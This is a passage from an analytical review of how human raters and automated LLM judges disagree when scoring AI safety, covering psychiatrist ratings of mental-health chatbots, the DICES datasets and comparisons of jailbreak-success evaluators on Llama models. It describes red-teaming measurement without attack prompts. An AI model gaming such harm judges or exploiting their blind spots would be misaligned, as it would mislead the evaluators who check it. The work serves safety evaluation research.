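All eight ICCs are "poor" on Cicchetti's scale. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The ICC for all factors pooled, 0.269, is higher than six of the eight separate ICCs, probably because it also reflects the raters' agreement that the chatbots did better on some factors than on others.

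In the interviews, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and mostly passed the ones that couldn't. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, so B failed safe replies that were cold enough to make someone close the chat. C stressed that a response suitable for one cultural community might be wrong for another.

The raters differed most on boundaries, which covers how clearly a chatbot states its limits. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in the interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A required only that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

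Jafari and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that more discussion would have helped. The psychiatrists had already had a calibration session, and a longer one might have produced conformity instead of independent judgement. To agree, one of them would have had to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. And there may be no right answer to find. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Psychiatrists also disagree about real patients. In the field trials of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 across diagnoses.

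### What one near-constant rater does to the figures

The very low figures for boundaries come mostly from rater C, who gave nearly every response the same score. A rater who does this can't agree with anyone about which responses are better, so the ICC drops regardless of how the other two score.

The published figures imply that A gave about 128 threes, 170 fours and 62 fives for boundaries. If B had copied all of those scores and C had always given a 2, two of the three raters would agree perfectly, but the ICC would be only about 0.12 and alpha about −0.2. The actual values are close, at 0.087 and −0.203.

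A negative alpha can mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, which is how Jafari and colleagues interpret theirs. It can also mean that the raters differed enough in overall strictness. Expected disagreement is calculated from pairs drawn from all the scores, including pairs from the same rater, while observed disagreement only compares different raters. A large, constant gap between raters can therefore make observed disagreement exceed expected disagreement, which makes alpha negative. Jafari and colleagues also point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A had given a 4, but this adds very little support for their interpretation because C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses.

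C's scores also distort the comparison of models. The raters disagreed most about boundaries when scoring GPT-5's responses, with an average distance of 0.92 points between each score and the mean of the three. If C's score is fixed at 2, that distance grows as A's and B's scores rise. The result may therefore only mean that A and B gave GPT-5 their highest scores on boundaries.

A and C still clearly applied different standards, and the interviews are good evidence of what those standards were. But they had essentially the same disagreement some 300 times, about whether a chatbot has to say that it is an AI.

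The rubric may also have caused much of the disagreement. A score of 4 requires a "clear role statement" and a recommendation of professional care where appropriate. A score of 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A response that has no disclaimer, makes no diagnosis and suggests seeing a doctor fits neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the other criteria. If the rubric had separate scores for disclaimers and overreach, A and C might have given similar scores on both while still disagreeing about whether chatbots need disclaimers.

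### Whether the disagreement was irreducible

Jafari and colleagues argue that C's ratings on the other factors fit a single coherent outlook, because C found the responses less adequate and more harmful than the other two raters did. This holds only if a higher score on the harm scales means more harm, which is how they interpret the scales in their results section. In the rubric in their appendix, however, a higher score means less harm. On severity, a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm.

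The psychiatrists had the rubric on screen while they rated, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 almost certainly mean that C considered the responses the least harmful. C's views could still be coherent, since a response can be harmless but inadequate. But C was not the strictest rater throughout, and A, whose outlook Jafari and colleagues call "safety-first", saw more potential for harm than C.

The harm scores also cluster near the top of the scale, with averages from 3.94 to 4.78. Such low variation between responses lowers the ICC by itself, so the ICC of 0.186 for severity doesn't show that the psychiatrists had incompatible ideas of harm.

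According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm divided the raters more than any other category. In the detailed results, the average distance from the mean score was 0.602 for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal ideation and 0.566 for self-harm. It was lowest for responses about ADHD, at 0.461. The difference between suicidal ideation and ADHD is statistically significant (interval 0.024 to 0.256), but it is about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

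The study also lacks the comparisons needed to call the disagreement irreducible. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so differences between outlooks can't be separated from differences between the three individuals. There was also only one calibration session. Jafari and colleagues conclude that further calibration could not address the differences, but they acknowledge in their limitations that it might address some of them, and their evidence supports this more cautious statement. They describe the study as an existence proof that other panels need to replicate.

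### Raters' backgrounds

Three raters are too few to link judgements to raters' characteristics. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to collect enough ratings to do this. One set has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. All 123 raters for this set were based in the United States, and Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. A second set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

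Raters answered 16 questions about each of the 350 conversations, covering possible problems such as bias, misinformation or political content. Aroyo and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater if that person answered "yes" to any of them. Under this rule, a rater who mistakenly answers "yes" to a random 1% of questions will label about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, including people who had finished suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. C's scores for boundaries would have looked suspicious under the second criterion, although C had a considered reason for them. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both DICES sets in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, and report that the researchers also treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as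 a warning sign, which they followed up by hand. This is sensible quality control, but it could remove people with unusual views from a dataset meant to capture such views. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet reliably separate sincere beliefs from errors.

A rater's background can affect whether they judge a chatbot conversation unsafe. In one conversation studied by Homan and colleagues, a user writes, "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters kept in the analysis, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% considered it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

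They chose that conversation as an illustration, and the overall pattern is weaker. Across all 1,340 conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. East Asian women, for example, were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to report a problem.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, tested more directly whether people rating the 350 conversations agreed more with members of their own group than with everyone else. They divided alpha within each group by the agreement between members and non-members, which they calculated much as Wong and colleagues did for cities. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with non-members. To see how large a ratio could arise by chance, they repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic details and recalculated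 the ratio.

| Group | Alpha within the group | Alpha with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Black raters | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White raters | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

No age group or gender had a ratio that differed significantly from what shuffling produced. Only the ratio for White men remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute this ratio to these raters choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Only nine raters were Asian women, so their low ratio is uncertain.

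Most of the disagreement is between people of similar age, race and gender. Alpha is at most 0.24 within any group that Prabhakaran and colleagues list as significant, and it would be much higher within groups than across them if demographics explained most of the disagreement. Some of the disagreement within groups may come from personal values that these categories don't capture, and some from error.

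The reasons raters disagree may also differ between tasks, even when agreement is similarly low. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares five datasets, including DICES and a large set of toxicity ratings. These two had similar alphas, 0.24 and 0.27, but demographics predicted the toxicity ratings well and the DICES ratings only weakly.

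When groups of raters do differ, the direction can depend on whom the content targets. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members and non-members of the group that a post targeted, as the red-teaming project STAR also did. Non-members gave lower toxicity ratings than members to content targeting Asian people, but higher ones to content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, so replacing non-members with members wouldn't reliably make a panel stricter.

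According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that individual rating habits and moral values predict safety labels better than demographics do, but that data on values is expensive to collect. In *Who and What?* (2026), a study of toxicity ratings, the only rater characteristics that predicted ratings in all three splits of the data were whether the rater was fine with seeing the post and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are nearly the same judgement as the toxicity rating itself, so the most predictive attitudes may not explain much about why raters disagree.

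### Working out a rater's policy from the labels

Oesterling and colleagues tried to infer raters' standards from their labels. They listed concepts that might matter to safety, such as "false factual claims presented as true" or "model: changing the subject", and had a language model mark which ones occurred in each DICES conversation. For each rater, an algorithm then searched for combinations of concepts that predicted the "unsafe" labels and produced a short list of rules. Under these rules, a conversation is unsafe if it matches at least one rule and safe otherwise. Researchers can compare two raters' lists to see where the raters' policies differ.

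They first tested the method on raters whose policies they knew. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat content about weapons as safe and another to treat content about drugs as safe, and the fitted rules correctly showed the difference. When they edited responses to remove whatever the rules had flagged, the language models that had labelled those responses usually changed their labels as predicted.

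The method also revealed patterns in DICES that a single coefficient would have hidden. Some raters objected when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic, presumably because it invited the user to continue. The experts labeled such questions safe, but the instructions left this unclear. In another conversation, the chatbot appeared to recommend tea for a cough. College-educated raters as a group called this unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less did not.

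However, these rules correctly predicted only 71% to 83% of the labels from the five language models, although the abstract gives the accuracy as over 80%. They were wrong on the other 17% to 29%, while any two of the language models gave conflicting labels on only 10% to 20% of items. When the rules' errors are at least as common as the disagreements the rules are supposed to explain, some apparent differences between two raters' policies will come from errors in fitting the rules.

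Oesterling and colleagues also appear to have used all 123 DICES raters, including the 19 that Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so some of what looks like a misunderstanding or an unusual policy may come from raters who weren't reading properly. Oesterling and colleagues say their method shows what raters disagree on "but not why", and they leave for future work whether clearer instructions would raise agreement.

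### Disagreement as error or as information

One side of the debate holds that most disagreement is error, which better rubrics and training can reduce. If a rater is asked whether a response breaks a written policy but applies a personal standard instead, the rater has answered a different question, and keeping that answer as a "perspective" makes the result less accurate. Raters also make slips, and correcting these doesn't discard anyone's values. If every disagreement counted as a legitimate view, an evaluator could never say that a rater was wrong, even one who hadn't read the response.

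Other researchers argue that disagreement often carries information that a single label discards. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty, the best-known advocates of this view in AI, reject the assumption that each item has one correct label. They propose collecting labels from many people so that the spread shows the range of reasonable interpretations. Under majority vote, a response that 51% of raters call unsafe gets the same label as one that every rater calls unsafe. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) describes the result as artificial data that hides real ambiguity.

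The label can also depend on which raters are hired. A majority of the whole pool rated the lynching conversation "unsafe", but an evaluator who had hired only the White raters would not have found a majority for that label.

In 2022, Barbara Plank coined the term "human label variation" for disagreement that has valid reasons. Jafari and colleagues cite a "perspectivist" proposal by Cabitza and colleagues to preserve such disagreement in the data instead of forcing a consensus. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025. They go further and call the standard idea of ground truth a fallacy that treats disagreement as technical noise.

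Each side is persuasive about different questions. Aroyo and Welty write that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. That is plausible for whether a joke is offensive, but not for whether a set of instructions would produce a working explosive, which a chemist can judge better than a hundred laypeople who disagree.

Treating disagreement as rater error works well once there is a clear policy, but somebody has to write that policy, and disagreement among careful raters is often the first sign that it left something out. On 30% of the DICES conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's majority label was "safe". This percentage doesn't show whether the crowd missed violations that trained staff recognised or was more tolerant than the experts.

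### How to tell them apart

The simplest way to tell whether raters disagree because of stable differences between them or because each one is inconsistent is to have them judge the same items twice. In the psychiatrists' study, the ICC for correctness means that real differences between responses account for about 20% of the variance in scores. The other 80% could come from stable differences between the psychiatrists or from each one's inconsistency, and the published scores are not enough to separate the two. If the reliability of one psychiatrist's repeated ratings were 0.90, inconsistency would account for 10% of the variance and stable differences for 70%. If it were 0.40, inconsistency would account for 60% and stable differences for 20%.

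In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people rated some of the same images again after five months. Their new scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.788, significantly higher than the correlation between different people's scores, so part of the disagreement was stable. DICES may contain similar evidence, since 13 people took part in both rounds of rating on the larger set and may have seen some conversations twice.

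A rater can be consistently wrong, because someone who misunderstands the instructions will probably misunderstand them again. An inconsistent rater isn't necessarily careless. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) describes one expert who divided the same text into segments in much the same way each time but labeled them differently. Some segments allowed more than one legitimate reading, and the expert may have noticed different readings at different times.

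In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used a better version of this test, in which people judge their earlier reasons as well as their labels. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose several labels for a pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they marked which of everyone's labels and explanations made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written them. If an annotator rejected all of their own explanations for a label, Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted that label as an error.

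In one pair of sentences, the first said that a newspaper insert might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents" and the second said that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the second sentence as following from the first, apparently after misreading the price, but later rejected that label, as did everyone else. Another annotator labelled the sentences contradictory and later rejected that label too, but two other annotators accepted it.

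Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed every label that the annotator who gave it had later rejected, and alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Disagreement fell from 65% to 50% of the level expected by chance, so roughly a quarter of it was error by the annotators' own standards. At least one annotator had made such an error on 188 of the 500 items. Most of the disagreement remained, however, and items still had an average of 1.5 different labels that at least one annotator stood by.

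Alpha rose to 0.69 when they kept only the labels that most of the other annotators accepted, but this increase is less informative because removing unpopular labels is bound to raise agreement. The exact shares also shouldn't be applied to safety ratings, because the task was about logic and language and the researchers chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Some annotators may also have changed their minds because a colleague's explanation persuaded them rather than because they noticed a mistake.

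For safety ratings, an evaluator could run the same two rounds on a few hundred responses. It would take less work to have the raters classify their disagreements afterwards. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators sorted disagreements into errors, cases where both answers were correct, and disagreements that only followed from an earlier one. The last category matters for rubrics with many questions. The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so a single disagreement about a response would often have counted twice.

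An evaluator can test whether the rubric is causing the disagreement by randomly assigning half of a new group of raters to the original wording and half to a revised version, then having everyone score the same responses. If agreement is much higher when the boundaries factor is split into disclaimers and overreach, the original wording was a large part of the problem. But higher agreement wouldn't show that the raters now shared values. For example, a rule that every response must say it comes from an AI would make A's and C's scores more similar even if A considered the rule pointless.

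Interviews can reveal reasons that nobody thought to include in the rubric, as C's did. But people often can't report accurately how they made a decision, and may invent a sensible reason afterwards. Oesterling and colleagues chose to study labels instead, partly because of this problem and partly because collecting explanations is costly. Invented reasons are a particular concern with the psychiatrists, who explained their ratings only after finishing all of them and were answering questions about why their scores had differed. The annotators in the sentence study, by contrast, wrote their explanations as they chose each label.

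Researchers can check some explanations against the ratings, however. If C rewarded only explicit reminders that the chatbot was an AI, most of the 28 responses that C didn't give a 2 should contain one. C's average implies that those 28 scored about 3.6 on average, so most of them scored above 2. Jafari and colleagues have released the responses and ratings, so researchers could search the text for the reminders.

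The best test of whether outlooks like A's, B's and C's cause disagreement is to compare agreement within and between groups. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their outlook before they start rating. An evaluator could use these declarations to recruit several psychiatrists for each outlook, then calculate the ratio that Prabhakaran and colleagues used. A ratio well above 1 would be much stronger evidence than three interviews. If psychiatrists with the same declared outlook agreed with each other no more than with the rest, the outlooks would explain little, and the evaluator should recheck the rubric or the raters' consistency.

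Raters' declared outlooks may well predict their ratings better than age, race or gender did in DICES. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns against assuming that group membership predicts what an individual will do. That caution also applies to professional outlooks, because two psychiatrists who both put safety first could still disagree about whether a chatbot needs a disclaimer.

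## Experiments that compare automated judges with human raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most red-teaming studies use software to judge whether responses are harmful. There is no answer key for harmfulness, so evaluators have to check the software's judgments against human ones. A success rate from a model judge is in effect an estimate of the rate human raters would have found if they had read every response.

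How well an automated judge agrees with human raters depends on which raters it is compared with. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, reanalysed SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had scored for qualities such as factual consistency. Alpha was 0.80 among the experts for factual consistency and about 0.5 among the crowdworkers for every quality, but at most 0.25 between the two groups. A judge that closely matched the experts would therefore score poorly when compared with the crowdworkers.

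A single person is an even weaker standard. Cuevas and colleagues' judge would have looked perfect on the Indian disinformation if the more lenient of the two authors had been the only one to check it.

Human raters can also be wrong, or at least less strict than their instructions require. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, the chosen judge was stricter about completeness than the majority of five experts in all seven cases where they differed. In four of these, the output had left out a column of results, and in two of those four, an expert noted the omission but still marked the output complete. The agreement figure counts these cases as errors by the judge, which seems unfair, so evaluators should read the disagreements before concluding that the judge was wrong.

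### Eight evaluators on the same responses

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers for the source of their definitions of harm. Only five had their own definition, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the model doing the judging, and 23 gave none. In most of the papers, the choice of evaluator therefore also determines what counts as harm. One author coded each paper before the two coders checked everything together, so these counts have no agreement figure.

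Wan and colleagues tested how much that choice matters by running eight evaluators from the papers on identical outputs. Two Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, each answered 520 harmful requests under the same attack, and the first author labelled all 1,040 responses without seeing the automated verdicts. The evaluators were a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers, and four prompts that asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a verdict, two of which spelled out criteria for harm. The "share correct" column below is calculated from the published error counts, and the last row shows an imaginary evaluator that never flags anything.

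| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Missed (of 48) | False alarms | Share correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 96.7% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 97.8% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 97.4% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 0.21 |
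| GPT-4o, 1–5 score, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 96.9% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 97.9% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 score, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 97.0% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 98.4% | 0.81 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 48 | 0 | 95.4% | 0 |

All of these evaluators have high raw accuracy, partly because successful attacks are rare. OpenAI Moderation, a general content filter, classified 92.3% of responses correctly but found only 13 of the 48 successful attacks. An evaluator that flagged nothing would have been more accurate. Wan and colleagues also tried a toxicity classifier, which was 95.1% accurate, but dropped it because it flagged three responses, none of them a labelled success. Kappa, which accounts for how rare successes are, ranges from 0.21 to 0.81 across the remaining evaluators.

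A judge can match the human success rate and still misclassify many individual responses. The GPT-4o judge that scored harm from 1 to 5 gave a success rate of 4.6% over the two models combined, the same as the human labels. But it missed 16 successes and counted 16 failures as successes, so a third of the responses it counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. On another model, the two kinds of error might not cancel.

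The errors didn't cancel out for two of the classifiers, which ranked the models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama-2 the higher attack success rate (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation gave Llama-3 the higher rate (7.7% against 3.5%). The human labels showed little difference, and the other six evaluators put the models within one percentage point of each other. After correction for the number of tests, the only statistically significant gap came from OpenAI Moderation, the worst of the eight evaluators.

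The two classifiers disagreed with the human labels for different reasons. OpenAI Moderation flagged 40 Llama-3 responses, but human raters labelled only 6 of them as successes. Of the other 34, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests for bombs or weapons. The filter processes the response without the request, and it wrongly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 labelled successes on Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Its criterion is whether a reply is an unambiguous example of what the user requested, so at least some of these misses probably reflect a stricter standard.

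A third cause is the cut-off for success. The 1-to-5 judge had a kappa of 0.65 when a score of 3 or more counted as a success. Counting only the maximum score, as some papers in the review do, cut the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3% and kappa to 0.31 on the same scores. The cut-off hardly mattered for the 0-to-10 judge, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10.

These kappas all measure agreement with one person, and another rater might well have used a different standard for fake news. If a second rater had rejected the 14 misinformation replies that the HarmBench classifier missed on Llama-3, and had otherwise agreed with the first author, the classifier's kappa would rise from 0.65 to 0.80. The kappa of the best GPT-4o judge, which must have accepted at least five of the 14, could fall from 0.81 to as low as 0.60. Llama-3's success rate would drop from 5.0% to 2.3%, and the HarmBench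 classifier's ranking of the two models would look correct. A consistent rater would presumably reject some Llama-2 replies too, which would narrow the gap between the models. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that evaluators differ, but much weaker evidence about which one is best.

The automated judges disagreed with one another on 112 responses. On the rest they were unanimous, and the human labels contradict their verdicts on at most seven. A team with little money for human rating could run several automated judges and have two or three people label the responses on which the judges disagree, plus a random sample of the rest in case all the judges make the same mistake.

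Wan and colleagues also tested a second, much stronger attack. All eight evaluators ranked it above the first, though the gap varied from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the evaluator. Nobody labelled the second attack's responses by hand.

### When accuracy and correlation mislead

Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is, even when no category is rare. In MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, raters read two conversations and decide which chatbot did better or whether they tied. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that human raters had an accuracy of 0.83 on this task but an alpha of only 0.48. The best judge they tested, Qwen 3, had an accuracy of 0.72 and an alpha of 0.43 against the human raters.

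The judge's accuracy of 0.72 seems good, but its alpha of 0.43 is below all the usual cut-offs. Human raters also fall below those cut-offs on this task, and the judge is much closer to them in alpha than in accuracy. One likely reason is that accuracy here means agreement with the majority of human votes, which gives human raters an advantage if the majority includes the vote of the person being scored. A judge's score is therefore hard to interpret without a human score calculated in the same way.

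Correlation can also make a judge look better than it is, because it isn't affected by consistent leniency. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found a judge that scored an average of 23 points too high on a 100-point scale, an error revealed only by separately calculating the average difference.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Wan and colleagues' first author could mark a response as unsure and come back to it, but eventually had to label every response a success or a failure. Most rating exercises force a choice like this. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing a choice can lead evaluators to pick the wrong automated judge.

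They focus on what they call *rating indeterminacy*, where a single rater considers more than one answer reasonable. This differs from disagreement between raters. For example, a rater deciding whether a sarcastic reply is toxic may find both "yes" and "no" defensible, because the context is missing or "toxic" isn't precisely defined. If the rater has to pick one, the fact that the other seemed nearly as good isn't recorded.

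The first row below follows an example from Guerdan and colleagues, in which 30% of people find both answers reasonable and split evenly between them. The two judges are invented, and their percentages show how often each judge gave each answer over repeated runs on the same reply.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Says "toxic" when forced to choose | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
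|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Judge X | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge Y | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

On forced choices, judge Y matches people exactly and judge X is 15 points too high. However, X assesses the reply as people do, except that it always answers "toxic" when in doubt. Suppose a website wants to hide any reply that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic. People's answers put this reply at 50%, so the site should hide it. The site would hide it if it used X but not if it used Y, yet an evaluator who had compared forced choices would have chosen Y.

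More forced-choice ratings wouldn't show how many people are sure and how many are torn. The 35% could come from 35% who are sure and nobody who is torn, or from 5% who are sure and 60% who are torn, half of whom chose that answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the underlying views only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem right.

They then tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each judge answered once by choosing a single answer and once by listing every reasonable one. The judges differed widely in how they chose when more than one answer seemed reasonable. When rating the fluency of summaries, for example, a judge that had chosen the negative answer would also accept the positive one about 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

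Judges picked by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those picked by comparing lists of reasonable answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, which tested eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on the toxicity task by forced choice and Mistral Small came seventh. Mistral Small was the best of the eight when measured against the full sets of reasonable answers, and Claude's decisions matched people's 30% less well.

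However, the existing datasets recorded only forced choices, not all the answers each person found reasonable, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed various rates at which people might be torn, within the range they had measured for the judges. When they assumed low rates, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the judge's answer with the whole spread of human answers, did almost as well as their own measure. The losses from using forced-choice measures became serious once they assumed that more than 20% to 30% of people who had chosen the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The study does not show whether real raters are torn that often.

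Guerdan and colleagues also define good performance in terms of reasonable answers, which favors a measure built on them. That definition suits a website that wants to hide anything people could plausibly find toxic, but it works less well for a red team that publishes a failure rate to predict forced yes-or-no verdicts.

Their remedies are cheap enough to adopt without settling this. An evaluator can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. If the forced-choice ratings already exist, raters can re-rate about 100 items by ticking every answer they consider reasonable, which recovered most of the lost information in the experiments. Each of these items may cost more to rate, because ticking several answers takes more thought.

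### Judges that agree with themselves

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same response because language models sample their words partly at random. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each, with identical prompts and settings, on deciding whether a summary was consistent with its article and on the MT-Bench comparison of chatbots. The accuracy figures below are for the summary task. They average the judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing would score 50%.

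| Judge | Alpha with itself, summaries | Alpha with itself, chatbots | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the chatbot comparisons. Many verdicts from a single run would have changed in a second run.

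Switching off sampling makes an automated judge give the same ratings on every run, which raises its alpha with itself to 1 without improving its accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that accuracy gets worse, but the drop of 0.2 to 0.7 points is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The main drawback is that a majority vote over identical runs can't correct errors, whereas a vote over three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

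Newer judges may be more consistent. The drug-discovery team ran each judge three times and got kappas of 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5. When the five human experts rated outputs a second time, their weighted kappa with their own first ratings was 0.69. The comparison is rough because the experts rated only five outputs twice and the two kinds of kappa differ slightly, but it gives no reason to think that people are more consistent than current models.

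Still, Tiwari's results show that consistency is a poor reason to trust an automated judge. Nine people scored 300 short answers from a very small language model on a scale of 0 to 100. Two small automated judges that can run on an evaluator's own computer scored each answer three times.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
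| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average bias | 23.0 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. Leniency doesn't explain the low correlations, since adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. On mathematics questions, LLaMA's scores barely correlated with the human scores (0.03), while Qwen's correlated moderately (0.51). The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either set did with the human scores, so checking one judge against the other would have made them seem closer to human judgment than they were.

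Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the gap either. The average correlation between pairs of the nine human raters was 0.967, and the lowest was 0.939. That is surprisingly high for a 100-point scale that covered writing and reasoning as well as facts. The three psychiatrists who rated mental-health responses had single-rater ICCs below 0.3, while the equivalent figure here is about 0.96. Tiwari doesn't say who the nine people were, and the methods section describes the detailed rubric only as the prompt for the automated judges. If the people worked from different instructions, that accounts for some of the gap. The finding that a judge can be consistent and wrong holds either way, but the exact correlations shouldn't be applied to other judges or panels.

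### Judges that match people as well as people match each other

Evaluators often compare judge–human agreement with human–human agreement, because an alpha or kappa of 0.7 between an automated judge and a person may be the highest achievable if two people reach only 0.65. Some now report that automated judges agree with people at least as much as people agree with each other.

In the drug-discovery study, the judges agreed with the majority vote of the five experts more than the experts agreed with each other, but according to the paper, this isn't a like-for-like comparison. A majority vote is less noisy than a single person's vote. Suppose five people and a judge each answer yes-or-no questions independently and are right 80% of the time. Any two of the people agree 68% of the time. The majority is right 94% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on about 76% of items, even though the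 judge is no more accurate than each person on the panel. A fair test would remove one person from the panel and compare both that person's answers and the judge's with those of the remaining people.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, avoided this problem by comparing individuals with individuals. They studied whether models that write out their reasoning reveal harmful content in it even when the final answer is safe. Two model judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, scored both the reasoning and the answer on 20 safety principles from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk). To check the judges, three people scored 80 pieces of text on the same principles. Kappa in the table measures agreement on whether a score was 4 or higher.

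| | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: same score | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Reasoning: kappa | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Final answer: same score | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| Final answer: kappa | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The judges' correlations were also higher, so they did better on every measure. Li and colleagues describe the sample as 1,600 scores (80 texts times 20 principles), but the 20 scores for one text aren't independent, because a rater who misreads the text may get several of them wrong. If the scores for each text were perfectly correlated, the sample would be equivalent to only 80 independent observations, and the standard error of an agreement rate of 85% would be 4 percentage points instead of 0.9. The true standard error is somewhere in between. The judges' lead in identical scores is 2.4 to 3.8 points, which could easily be due to chance if the scores for each text are strongly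 correlated.

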